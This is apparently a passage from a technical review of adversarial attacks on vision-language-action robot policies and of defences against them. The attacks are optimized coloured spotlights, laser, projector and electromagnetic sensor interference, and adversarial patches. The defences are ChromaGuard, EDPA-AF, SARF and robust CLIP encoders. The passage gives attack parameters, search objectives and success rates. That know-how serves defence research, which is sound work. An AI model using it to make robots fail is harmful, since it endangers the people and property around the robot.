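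Random lamps reduced OpenVLA's average success from 76.5% to 62%, and the lamps found by the search reduced it to 37%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 95.3%, 74% and 52%. π0.5, the successor to π0, was much less affected, with 96%, 95% and 88%. It was more sensitive to object orientation, which has three parameters. On the Spatial suite, it completed 82% of runs with random orientations and 2% with the worst ones found. Widening the spread around those worst orientations tenfold brought success back to 82%, so the harmful region is narrow. Some of the loss may occur simply because a tipped-over bowl is harder to pick up.

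Liu and colleagues also trained π0.5 on the worst cases from their search. Success rose from 87.7% to 93.7% under the worst light and from 14.2% to 43.2% under the worst orientations, while clean success fell by one point. Their baseline was the original π0.5. A comparison with a policy trained on random lamps and orientations would have been more informative, because it would show how much the search contributed.

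### A coloured spotlight

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) present FLARE, an attack that uses a coloured lamp. The attacker controls six parameters: the light's hue, saturation and brightness value, and the lamp's intensity, height and beam width. The lamp stands at a fixed point, aims at the centre of the workspace and stays the same in every run. The attacker does not need the policy's weights.

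The search scores each setting by running the policy and comparing the gripper's path with its path in normal light. If $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the normal and attacked positions at step $t$, the score for a run of $N$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|p_t-p'_t\| + 2\,\|p_N-p'_N\| + 5F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The score favours lamps that send the arm far off course over lamps that merely stop it from finishing. The search tried 300 settings, the first 50 at random. It then used a form of Bayesian optimization, which learns from earlier scores which settings are worth trying next. To save time, each trial used only five of a suite's ten tasks, and the next trial used the other five. One search took between 4 and 14 hours on a single graphics card.

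Watanabe and colleagues tested two versions of SmolVLA, one trained normally and one trained with random colour augmentation. The augmentation shifted the hue of each training image by any amount, multiplied its saturation by up to 4 and its brightness by 0.2 to 3, and made smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. The table gives success rates over 500 runs per suite, and its last column comes from a test with greyscale images.

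| Suite | Training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimized spotlight | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Ordinary | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Spatial | Random colour | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object | Ordinary | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Object | Random colour | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Long | Ordinary | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Long | Random colour | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

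The optimized light made the ordinary policy fail completely and in one run moved the gripper 115.5 centimetres from its normal path. OpenVLA did almost as badly, with success rates of 1.6% on Spatial and about 11% on the other two suites. But random spotlights had already caused 62% to 91% of SmolVLA's drop in success, depending on the suite. Random lamps did much less harm in *Eva-VLA*, probably because Liu and colleagues used no coloured light and excluded extreme exposure. How close random sampling comes to the worst case therefore depends on how much of the perturbation set is harmful, as well as on the number of parameters.

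Random colour augmentation restored nearly all of the lost success, although the policy had never seen a rendered spotlight in training. Watanabe and colleagues do not state whether they searched for a new light against the augmented policy. On two of the suites, the augmented policy did slightly better under the optimized light than under random ones. The differences could be due to chance, but a successful new search should have found a light that reduced success more than random ones did, so these results look more like those of a fixed attack.

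### Robustness at the price of colour

The greyscale column suggests that the augmented policy may have become robust by learning to ignore colour. Removing all colour from the camera image barely affected it, while the ordinary policy failed nearly every task. LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so a policy can ignore colour there without performing worse. The test alone does not prove that the policy ignores colour when it is available, because the policy might normally use colour and rely on shape only when colour is removed.

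Watanabe and colleagues therefore ran two tasks on a physical arm. In the first, the robot puts a red ball in a bin, with no other ball on the table. In the second, a red and a blue ball of the same shape lie on the table, and the instruction names one of them. They trained the policies on 50 demonstrations of the first task and 240 of the second, and tested each policy 40 times on the first and 80 times on the second.

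| Policy | Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA | Random colour | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5 | Random colour | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
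| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

With one ball, random colour augmentation protected SmolVLA as expected. With two balls, it reduced success in normal light from 78.8% to 48.8%. The robot picked up the wrong ball in about 37 of its 41 failures and the right one in 39 runs, so its choice between them was close to random. The ordinary policy picked the wrong ball only about twice in 80 runs.

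The augmentation broke the condition that the demonstrated action must still be correct after the image changes. Rotating every hue by 120 degrees turns the red ball green and the blue ball red. The demonstration for "pick up the red ball" still moves the arm to the ball that now looks green. After enough such examples, colour no longer predicts the action, and training favours a policy that ignores colour.

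The remedy, ChromaGuard, keeps the same random changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but leaves hue alone. With it, SmolVLA completed 95.0% of the two-ball runs in normal light, where it never picked the wrong ball, and 88.8% under the spotlight. When there was no attack, it did better than the ordinary policy, perhaps because the extra variety makes up for a small training set.

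Saturation and brightness also help define some colours. In a harder test, the robot had to tell red from pink, which differ mainly in those two properties. ChromaGuard still did best, with 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, but every failure under the spotlight came from choosing the wrong object. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) points to the same difficulty with different policies. Under coloured LED light, performance fell most on the real-robot tasks that required the arm to pick out particular blocks by appearance.

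The width of the random ranges made a large difference. When Watanabe and colleagues narrowed saturation to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value and brightness to between 0.8 and 1.2, success under the spotlight in the two-ball task fell from 88.8% to 45.0%. When they kept the other ranges wide but did not vary brightness, success was 60.0%. Each variant had only 40 trials, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

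Results for π0.5 were weaker. ChromaGuard protected it well with one ball, and it completed 77.5% of runs under the spotlight, compared with 25.0% after ordinary training. With two balls, π0.5 with ChromaGuard completed only 51.3% of runs in normal light and chose the wrong ball in every failure. The ordinary π0.5 had the same problem and completed 47.5%, so there was little ability to tell the colours apart for ChromaGuard to preserve. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training is the cause. With 80 trials per condition, each figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the two-ball results in normal light are too close to reliably distinguish the three versions of π0.5.

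Watanabe and colleagues call ChromaGuard adversarial training and give the min-max formula for it, but they sample uniformly at random from wide ranges because an exact search would take too much computation. By the definitions used here, that is domain randomization with a carefully chosen perturbation set. The good results for SmolVLA are evidence that choosing the set well helps, but they leave open whether a search would have done better.

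### Interference with cameras and microphones

*Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, also describes its defence as adversarial training. (This is a different team from the one that made patches on OpenVLA and transferred them to other policies.) The paper studies attacks that interfere with the robot's sensors from outside, and simulates eight of them.

Six of them target the camera. A laser can saturate the sensor, or put coloured stripes across the picture by flickering while the camera reads the image row by row. A projector can add a false image. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the data on its way from the sensor, which leaves purple stripes or joins parts of different frames. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor used for image stabilization, so that the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. The other two attacks target the microphone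 that receives the robot's spoken instructions. One drowns out the instruction, and the other adds a command not to move.

For some attacks, the researchers recorded the effect on real hardware and blended it into LIBERO images. For others, they followed simulation methods or documented effects from earlier security research. Each camera attack had three strengths, usually set by a single number such as the weight of the laser pattern or the number of stripes. Strong laser blinding reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% on all four suites and OpenVLA-OFT's to 5.6% on the Object suite.

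To harden the policies, Lu and colleagues first trained them on clean data and then on a mixture in which 30% of the data was attacked. They chose each attack's type from the six camera attacks and its strength between weak and strong, both at random, rather than searching for the worst case. They left out the microphone attacks.

The next table averages their results over the four suites and, in the attacked columns, over all six camera attacks at medium strength.

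| Policy | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.7% | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.4% | 86.6% | 95.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

Hardening helped OpenVLA most, but unevenly. Its average success rose from almost nothing to 44.4% under ultrasound blur and from 24.4% to 68.2% under laser stripes. Under projected images it rose only from 42.5% to 45.2%, and under interference that joins parts of different frames it was only 15.6% after hardening. The other policies had less to gain because they already tolerated medium attacks fairly well. Lu and colleagues put the average loss of clean success at about 3%, but their figures give 1.4 percentage points.

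These gains apply to the kinds and strengths of attack used in training. The published results for the hardened policies cover only medium-strength attacks in simulation, where three of the four policies already did well without hardening. On a physical arm, the unhardened policies did much worse than the simulation suggests. π0-FAST completed all ten runs without interference and none under any of the six camera attacks, though it had averaged 82% at medium strength in simulation. The simulated attacks were clearly too mild for this policy, although Lu and colleagues consider the two sets of results closely aligned. A policy trained only on the simulated range may therefore be unprepared for real interference, whether training samples that range at random or searches it for the worst case.

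### When to sample and when to search

To defend against patches and small changes to every pixel, the defender has to search for worst-case patterns during training. An attacker's patterns are so rare among all possible ones that random training will never include them. Widening the random range does not help, because random patches can already use the full range of every pixel.

Wide random sampling is a sensible starting point for lighting, blur and sensor faults. These changes have few parameters, so a long training run covers them densely with almost no extra computation. If the changes arise by accident, as when daylight shifts, minimizing the average loss is also the right objective, as long as the random draws are about as varied as the conditions the robot will meet. Minimizing the worst-case loss would make the policy concentrate on settings that may hardly ever occur.

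Choosing between random variation and worst-case search is harder when someone can pick the lamp. A single FLARE search takes hours, so running one for every weight update isn't feasible. Training on the worst of ten random draws takes less compute, and the results of Engstrom and colleagues suggest that it can be much better than training on one. But training SmolVLA on LIBERO took 114 hours on one graphics card, and the same sixfold increase would bring that to about four weeks. RobustVLA, the training method of Guo and colleagues, is coarser and concentrates on whichever kinds of disturbance do the most harm.

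Worst-case search cannot fix a badly chosen perturbation set, and may make it more damaging. For the instruction "pick up the red ball", the most harmful hue change makes the blue ball look red. A worst-case search would keep picking that change, and each time training would teach the policy to go to the ball that does not look red. Before using either method, a defender should list what the robot's instructions can refer to, such as colour, position or size, and limit the changes to ones that preserve those distinctions. The tests should include tasks that depend on them, because the LIBERO results did not reveal that SmolVLA had stopped using colour.

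## Fine-tuning only the vision encoder on attacked images

Xu et al. and Zhang et al. each defended OpenVLA by retraining only its vision encoder on patched images. The encoder has 600 million parameters, only about 8% of the policy's total, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the main entry point for adversarial images.

Freezing the other 92% of the model preserves what the backbone has learned about instructions and actions. The fine-tuned encoder has the same size and structure as the original, so the policy runs as fast as before, and a defender can swap it in without retraining anything else.

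The drawback is that the backbone was trained on the original encoder's features, so an encoder that resisted patches but represented a bowl differently would be useless to it. Both defences therefore keep a copy of the original encoder and train the new one to match its features.

The encoder may also have lost some robustness during robot training, before any adversarial fine-tuning. According to the survey, VLA developers usually freeze the encoder or train it only lightly, to preserve what it learned from web images. OpenVLA's developers trained it fully because the robot needed finer spatial detail, although *OpenVLA* acknowledges that a frozen encoder might better preserve the robust features from earlier training. If full training did weaken the encoder, fine-tuning it on attacked images partly repairs that damage. This would fit Xu and colleagues' guess that OpenVLA's encoder overfits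 to the appearance of robot arms.

### How EDPA-AF trains the encoder

EDPA-AF, the defence of Xu and colleagues, begins with an exact copy of the original encoder and a 50 by 50 pixel patch of random noise. It then repeats these steps 50,000 times:

1. Take a batch of camera images and their instructions from the LIBERO demonstrations.
2. At every 1,000th step, discard the current patch and start again from random noise.
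3. Paste the patch into the images and adjust its pixels once, with a step size of 2/255, to increase the EDPA loss. The change in the tile features has 80% of the weight in this loss, and the change in how well they match the instruction has 20%.
4. Paste in the adjusted patch and update the encoder once to reduce the loss below.

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}_v}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha_2\,\big\|\mathcal{E}_v(v)-\mathcal{E}_v^{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|^2+(1-\alpha_2)\,\big\|\mathcal{E}_v(v\oplus\delta)-\mathcal{E}_v^{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|^2\Big]$$

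Here $v$ is the clean image, $v\oplus\delta$ is that image with the patch pasted in, $\mathcal{E}_v^{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\mathcal{E}_v$ is the one being trained. The term with $\alpha_2$ keeps the features of clean images close to those from the original encoder. The other term moves the features of the patched image towards the original encoder's features for the clean image. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha_2$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

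Suppose a tile's feature vector had only two numbers. The original encoder outputs (1.0, 0.0) for a tile that shows part of the bowl, and (0.2, 0.9) for the same tile when a patch appears elsewhere in the image. The squared distance is 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45. The clean term is zero at the start because the two encoders are still identical, so the loss is half of 1.45, or about 0.73. If training moves the patched features to (0.9, 0.2) and the clean ones to (0.9, 0.1), the loss falls to half of 0.05 plus half of 0.02, or 0.035. The policy is then slightly less accurate on clean images, but the patch affects it much less.

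If the patched features matched the original clean ones exactly, the frozen backbone would output the same action. The training therefore needs no demonstrated actions. Both terms depend only on the encoder's output, so EDPA-AF never runs the 7-billion-parameter language model and needs far less compute than adversarial training of the whole policy.

EDPA-AF also departs from the standard min-max recipe. It takes one search step per batch instead of the seven that Mądry and colleagues used, but it carries the patch over to the next batch. The patch therefore gradually becomes harmful across many images, as a printed card has to be. The search and the training also use different losses. The search finds the patches that are most harmful as measured by the EDPA loss, and these may not be the ones that most increase the squared distance used in training.

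The resets are meant to stop the encoder from adapting to a single patch. Over 50,000 steps, it trains against about 50 patches, each at many stages of development. Little of that training is spent on weak patches, because at 2/255 per step a mid-grey pixel can reach black or white in 64 steps. Xu and colleagues tested several attack settings, but not other reset intervals or other weights for the defence's two terms, so it's unclear how much either choice matters.

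Patches that cover important objects cause a problem. OpenVLA's encoder divides the image into 16 rows of 16 tiles, and a 50-pixel square patch touches 16 to 25 of the 256 tiles. For those tiles, the training target is the feature vector of whatever the patch hides. The encoder can infer bare table from its surroundings, but if the patch hides the bowl, training pushes the encoder to output features for a bowl that isn't visible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some training patches cover objects and may harm the encoder, because their recorded images don't come with object positions.

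### Results of EDPA-AF

The table shows OpenVLA's success rates before and after EDPA-AF. Xu and colleagues do not report making new patches against the hardened encoder, so these rates are best read as results for fixed attacks.

| Suite | Random noise patch | UADA | UPA | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 65.2% → 80.6% | 1.1% → 34.6% | 0.9% → 53.4% | 0% → 60.6% |
| Object | 60.8% → 84.0% | 7.5% → 41.2% | 7.9% → 56.1% | 0% → 41.4% |
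| Goal | 62.1% → 77.0% | 1.4% → 8.4% | 1.1% → 31.7% | 0% → 26.1% |
| Long | 25.1% → 49.8% | 0.4% → 2.6% | 0.4% → 13.3% | 0% → 8.8% |
| Average | 53.3% → 72.9% | 2.6% → 21.7% | 2.6% → 38.6% | 0% → 34.2% |

Random-noise patches became almost harmless. On every suite, the hardened policy's success rate with a noise patch was within 1.5 points of its rate with no patch. The encoder has evidently learned to tolerate a patch in the image, and the remaining failures come from the optimized patterns.

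The fine-tuning also gave some protection against attacks not used in training. On average, the hardened policy did slightly better against UPA than against EDPA, although it had trained only on EDPA patches. Protection against UADA was much weaker, particularly on Goal and Long, where the policy still failed more than 90% of runs. UADA and UPA both use the gradient of the whole policy, so using that gradient does not explain why the policy was better protected against UPA.

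The benefit also differs sharply between suites. Under EDPA, the hardened policy kept 74% of its clean success on Spatial, 50% on Object, 34% on Goal and 17% on Long. Longer tasks give the patch more chances to cause a failure, but this explains only part of the drop. Spatial runs have a limit of 220 steps and Long runs 520. If the patch added the same risk at every step, a policy that kept 74% over 220 steps would keep about 49% over 520, nearly three times the actual 17%. Long tasks also involve more objects and more separate grasps, so a small error in the features may be more harmful there.

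EDPA-AF may work better than these figures suggest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes developers of AGSD, later ran EDPA-AF themselves in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*. They also applied it to OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which Xu and colleagues had attacked but not defended. The next table gives their success rates under fixed EDPA patches, with 500 runs per figure. For OpenVLA-OFT, they attacked the fixed and wrist cameras at the same time with separate patches.

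| Policy | Suite | Undefended | EDPA-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| π0 | Goal | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| π0 | Long | 32.8% | 72.6% |

On OpenVLA, the success rates in the later paper were more than twice those Xu and colleagues had found, at 60.4% against 26.1% on Goal and 27.6% against 8.8% on Long. These gaps are too large to be due to chance over this many runs. Both teams trained the encoder for 50,000 steps and began with policies that failed every run under EDPA, so the difference probably lies in the details of the training or in the test patches. The later paper does not discuss the difference, which leaves the protection that EDPA-AF gives OpenVLA on these suites uncertain by a factor of two or three.

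OpenVLA-OFT and π0 recover much more fully. These policies failed less often to begin with, so the encoder may have had less to correct. π0 also trained on all four suites at once, which gave its encoder more varied images. But these results also come from fixed patches, and success on OpenVLA-OFT dropped considerably when the team optimized new patches against the hardened policy.

### SARF adds attention to the loss

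EDPA-AF gives every tile the same weight, whether it shows the gripper or an empty corner of the table. Zhang and colleagues object that a robot relies on a few small regions, so an encoder can match most of the image well and still get those regions wrong.

Attention can also greatly magnify a small error. The language model calculates a score for each tile and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. If all 256 tiles had equal scores, each would get 0.4% of the attention. Raising one tile's score by 5 would multiply its share relative to any other tile by $e^5$, or about 148, and give it 37% of the total. The change in that tile's features might barely affect a loss that averages over all the tiles.

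Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF) uses two copies of the policy. The teacher is the original policy and sees the clean image. The student sees the patched version, and only its vision encoder learns. Training pushes the student to behave internally as the teacher does, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}+1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$$

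The feature loss compares the direction of each tile's feature vector in the student, $z_i^S$, with its direction in the teacher, $z_i^T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(z_i^S,\,z_i^T)$$

It is zero when the two vectors in each of the $N$ pairs point the same way. This term is similar to the patched term in EDPA-AF but ignores the length of the vectors. SARF has no separate term for clean images and relies on the feature loss to preserve what the encoder learned before fine-tuning.

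The attention loss covers only the tokens that determine the action. For each of these tokens $q$ and each attention head $h$ (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel), it compares how the teacher and the student distribute their attention over the tiles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in Q}D_{\text{JS}}\big(P^{T}_{h,q}\,\|\,P^{S}_{h,q}\big)$$

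$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the teacher gives 50% of its attention to the gripper, 40% to the bowl and 10% to the place where the patch will go. If the student gives 80% to the patch and 10% each to the gripper and the bowl, the divergence is 0.28. Training adjusts the encoder so that the patch's tiles attract less attention.

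The geometry loss concerns how tiles relate to one another. Let $G_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the features of tiles $i$ and $j$, and let $m_i$ be the largest amount of attention that any word of the instruction gives tile $i$ in the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,(G_{ij}^{S}-G_{ij}^{T})^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=(m_i\,m_j)^2$$

The weight $M_{ij}$ is large only if both tiles are relevant to the instruction. Two tiles with relevance 0.5 each have a weight of 0.0625. If the relevance of one drops to 0.05, the weight falls by a factor of 100. Training therefore preserves the structure of the bowl and the gripper, and gives little weight to the background.

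SARF adds no computation when the robot runs, but training it takes more computation than training EDPA-AF. The language-model backbone computes the attention, so each update has to run the backbone and pass gradients back through it to the encoder, even though the backbone's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues applied SARF only to OpenVLA, where they could read the attention of the action tokens directly. For a flow-matching policy such as π0, a defender would first have to identify the corresponding attention.

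### SARF in simulation

SARF restored nearly all of OpenVLA's success. These are its success rates under each attack:

| Suite | UADA | UPA | EDPA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.8% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Object | 86.8% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Goal | 75.4% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| Long | 46.8% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| Average | 73.2% | 74.0% | 72.6% | 71.4% |

Zhang and colleagues re-optimized the AGSD patches against the hardened policy, so this column is a harder test than the others. Even so, the patches lowered SARF's success rate from its clean level by no more than about six points on the three shorter suites and about ten on Long.

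The comparison with EDPA-AF is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues report success rates under EDPA of 72.6% for SARF and 34.2% for EDPA-AF. But their average results for EDPA-AF match those of Xu and colleagues to the decimal in all 20 combinations of suite and condition that both teams list, so Zhang and colleagues probably took the numbers from the earlier paper instead of running the defence again.

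The later paper by Zhang and colleagues offers a better comparison because it reports new results for EDPA-AF alongside SARF. Under EDPA, SARF completed 74.6% of runs on Goal and EDPA-AF completed 60.4%. On Long, the figures were 46.0% and 27.6%. SARF's lead on these suites is therefore 14 to 18 points, not the 37 to 49 points that the original paper implies. This lead still counts in SARF's favour, because EDPA is the attack that EDPA-AF trains against. The gap is far larger under AGSD, because EDPA-AF gives OpenVLA almost no protection against that attack.

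### Trials on a physical arm

Zhang and colleagues also tested both defences on the PiPER arm against the printed AGSD patch that had defeated the undefended policy, again with 100 trials per condition.

| Task | Undefended | EDPA-AF | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| Open a drawer | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| Stack | 14% | 29% | 58% |
| Average | 23.0% | 40.7% | 65.0% |

Each average covers 300 trials, so chance does not explain SARF's lead of 24 points over EDPA-AF. SARF came within seven points of the 72.0% that the undefended policy achieved without a patch. It had the most trouble with stacking, which requires the most precise movements.

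The printed patch was much less effective than the simulated one. EDPA-AF completed 40.7% of the physical trials, but under 4% of simulated runs with AGSD patches. Even the undefended policy, which failed every simulated run, completed 23.0% of the physical trials. Printing, viewing angle and camera noise presumably weaken the pattern. The team also used the same printed patch on all three policies instead of making a new one for each defence, so SARF faced an adaptive attack only in simulation.

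Zhang and colleagues did not run the hardened policies on the arm without a patch, so SARF's failures could have come from the patch or from damage to the encoder.

On a real arm, EDPA-AF did somewhat better against the kind of patch it had trained on. In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues tested it with π0 on a PiPER arm, using printed EDPA patches. EDPA-AF raised average success on four tasks from 20.3% to 48.5%, while the undefended policy reached 68.0% with no patch. In simulation it had brought π0 most of the way back to its clean success rate, so the simulated results again poorly predicted how much a defence recovers on a real robot.

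### VLAGuard, a close relative

*VLAGuard*, by Dongfu Yin and Jinquan Zhang, who also worked on SARF, uses the same three losses and adds a fourth. A patch that has captured the policy's attention tends to hold it from one frame to the next, so the fourth loss compares how the teacher's and student's attention moves between consecutive frames, over windows of four frames. This trains the student to shift its attention from the gripper to the target when the teacher does.

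This loss raised average success on LIBERO only slightly, from 71.4% to 74.1%, under patches that Yin and Zhang optimized against the hardened encoder. They also report 2,000 trials on a PiPER arm, covering five tasks under four conditions. Average success under a printed patch was 23.0% with no defence, 40.6% with EDPA-AF and 67.4% with the new method.

These results are not independent support for SARF. The stacking success rates for the undefended policy and for EDPA-AF are identical in the two papers, so some of the trials may be the same. Several of *VLAGuard*'s simulation results for EDPA-AF also appear in the wrong place. For example, it lists EDPA-AF's success rate on Long under EDPA as 46.0%, which is SARF's result for that test. Xu and colleagues found 8.8% for EDPA-AF.

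### Testing whether attention matters more than features

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it helps far more to correct where the policy looks than to correct what its features represent across the whole image. Their main evidence is a set of training runs on the Spatial suite in which they left out one or two of the losses:

| Losses used | No patch | Random patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.0% |
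| Features and geometry | 85.8% | 55.4% | 12.5% |
| Attention and geometry | 68.4% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| Features and attention | 86.0% | 78.5% | 64.2% |
| Attention only | 65.3% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
| Geometry only | 62.1% | 40.2% | 18.4% |

Without the attention loss, the policy succeeded in only 12.5% of runs under AGSD. Removing either the feature loss or the geometry loss lowered success by about 20 points, so attention matching contributes most. But it is not enough on its own. A policy trained with only the attention loss succeeded in 45.6% of attacked runs, compared with 83.0% for all three losses together, and its success with no patch in view fell by about 20 points.

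The table also lacks the most relevant comparison, a policy trained with the feature loss alone. EDPA-AF comes closest, but it trains on EDPA patches. SARF's student presumably trained on AGSD patches, like the student in *VLAGuard*, which trained on patches from a nearly identical attack. EDPA-AF's poor result under AGSD could therefore come from its training patches as well as its loss.

The version without the attention loss is not a good substitute for EDPA-AF either. It completed 55.4% of runs with a random patch, while the undefended policy completed 64.2%. EDPA-AF, which matches only features, raised success in the same kind of test from 65.2% to 80.6%, so matching features can evidently work much better than it did in this experiment. EDPA-AF may have done better because it also keeps the features of clean images stable.

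A more serious doubt concerns the figures themselves. Eight results in a similar table in *VLAGuard* match SARF's exactly, including the standard deviations, yet SARF's table covers the Spatial suite and *VLAGuard*'s covers LIBERO as a whole, where success is normally about ten points lower. The two tables can hardly both be correct as labelled. One of the matching results is the 87.5% failure rate without the attention loss, and the case for attention relies heavily on that number.

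Looking and representing are also not fully separate, because SARF changes only the encoder, and the frozen backbone computes attention from the encoder's features. If the student's features matched the teacher's exactly, its attention would match too. But a policy can attend to the right tile while the features there are still corrupted. The attention loss is therefore best understood as a way of choosing which feature errors to correct first. That would explain why it adds so much to the feature loss but does much less alone.

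Features and attention are also hard to separate in the attacks. Xu and colleagues placed an EDPA patch in the top left corner of the image and measured the attention from the instruction's words to each region. Attention moved to the patch in the first and last layers of the language model, although the attack had not optimized for attention. A patch of random noise in the same corner changed attention only slightly.

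Another method is to alter the policy's internal features directly, without retraining. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched a UADA patch on and off during runs and found a feature whose activity rose and fell with it. They subtracted that feature's contribution whenever a simple detector flagged a patch.

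When the patch appeared ten times per run on the Long suite, success rose only slightly, from 26.0% to 32.4% for π0.5 and from 6.2% to 7.6% for SmolVLA. A perfect detector would not have helped much, since π0.5 completed only 29.2% of runs when Horiba and colleagues told the system exactly when the patch was present. With no patch, subtracting the feature all the time cut π0.5's success from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the policy also uses that feature for ordinary tasks.

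This suggests that a patch does its damage through many internal features, and that a defence has to correct them together, as EDPA-AF and SARF both do. It does not show that attention matters more, because Horiba and colleagues neither measured nor corrected attention. A direct test would copy the attention weights from a clean run into an attacked one while leaving the attacked features as they are, then copy the clean features while leaving the attacked attention weights. If clean attention alone restored most of the lost success, Zhang and colleagues would be right.

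## Reusing a hardened vision encoder for new tasks

Hardening only the vision encoder takes less compute than hardening the whole policy, but a developer may have to do it many times. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT both have a separate policy for each LIBERO suite, and each policy has its own version of the encoder. Xu and colleagues trained the encoder for 50,000 steps on batches of 16 images. At that rate, four suites take 200,000 steps, and each policy specialized for a new task adds 50,000.

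One way to avoid repeating adversarial training for every policy is to build each one on an encoder that is already robust. Another is to harden the encoders of a few policies, record how their weights changed, and add the same change to other policies. Researchers have tested robust encoders in models that answer questions about images, but apparently not in robots. Zhang and colleagues have tested the second method on three VLAs and a physical arm.

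### Robust versions of CLIP

Most work on robust encoders concerns CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them, both use CLIP's image encoder with frozen weights, so one robust replacement could protect both.

TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to harden an image encoder. It compares each ImageNet photograph with one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a dog", and uses adversarial training to teach the encoder to match the photograph to the right sentence even after small changes to every pixel. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that this training fits the encoder to ImageNet's categories and can distort its features for everything else. They also note that it constrains only the direction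 of each feature vector, so the length can change, and LLaVA's language model is sensitive to both.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither categories nor text. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ is the one in training, and $z$ is an attacked image in which no pixel value differs from the clean image $x$ by more than $\epsilon$. The later EDPA-AF uses nearly the same loss for patched images. FARE needs no separate term for clean images, because the unchanged image is one of the permitted values of $z$. If even the worst $z$ has features close to the original ones, the clean image must as well.

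*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder by attaching it to a small language model with 450 million parameters, which describes each image before and after an attack. Training makes the original description more probable for both the clean and attacked images, and makes the description produced under attack less probable for the attacked image. Only the encoder's weights change, and Liu and colleagues then move the encoder to the much larger LLaVA.

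The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The three robust encoders were trained against changes of up to 2/255.

| Encoder | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| AdPO | 73.6% | 37.6% |

AdPO's lead is uncertain because Liu and colleagues probably didn't run the same attack on all four encoders. They seem to have copied the other three rows from Schlarmann and colleagues, whose numbers match to the decimal. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that AdPO still did better than FARE under a stronger series of attacks, but both remained weak.

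They blame the requirement that the new encoder imitate the old one, which limits how far its features can change. They instead used encoders adversarially trained on web images and captions, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to use the new features. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, average accuracy on four sets of questions was 25.9%, compared with 14.2% for FARE and 0% for the original CLIP. Without an attack, the figures were 51.9%, 48.5% and 54.5%.

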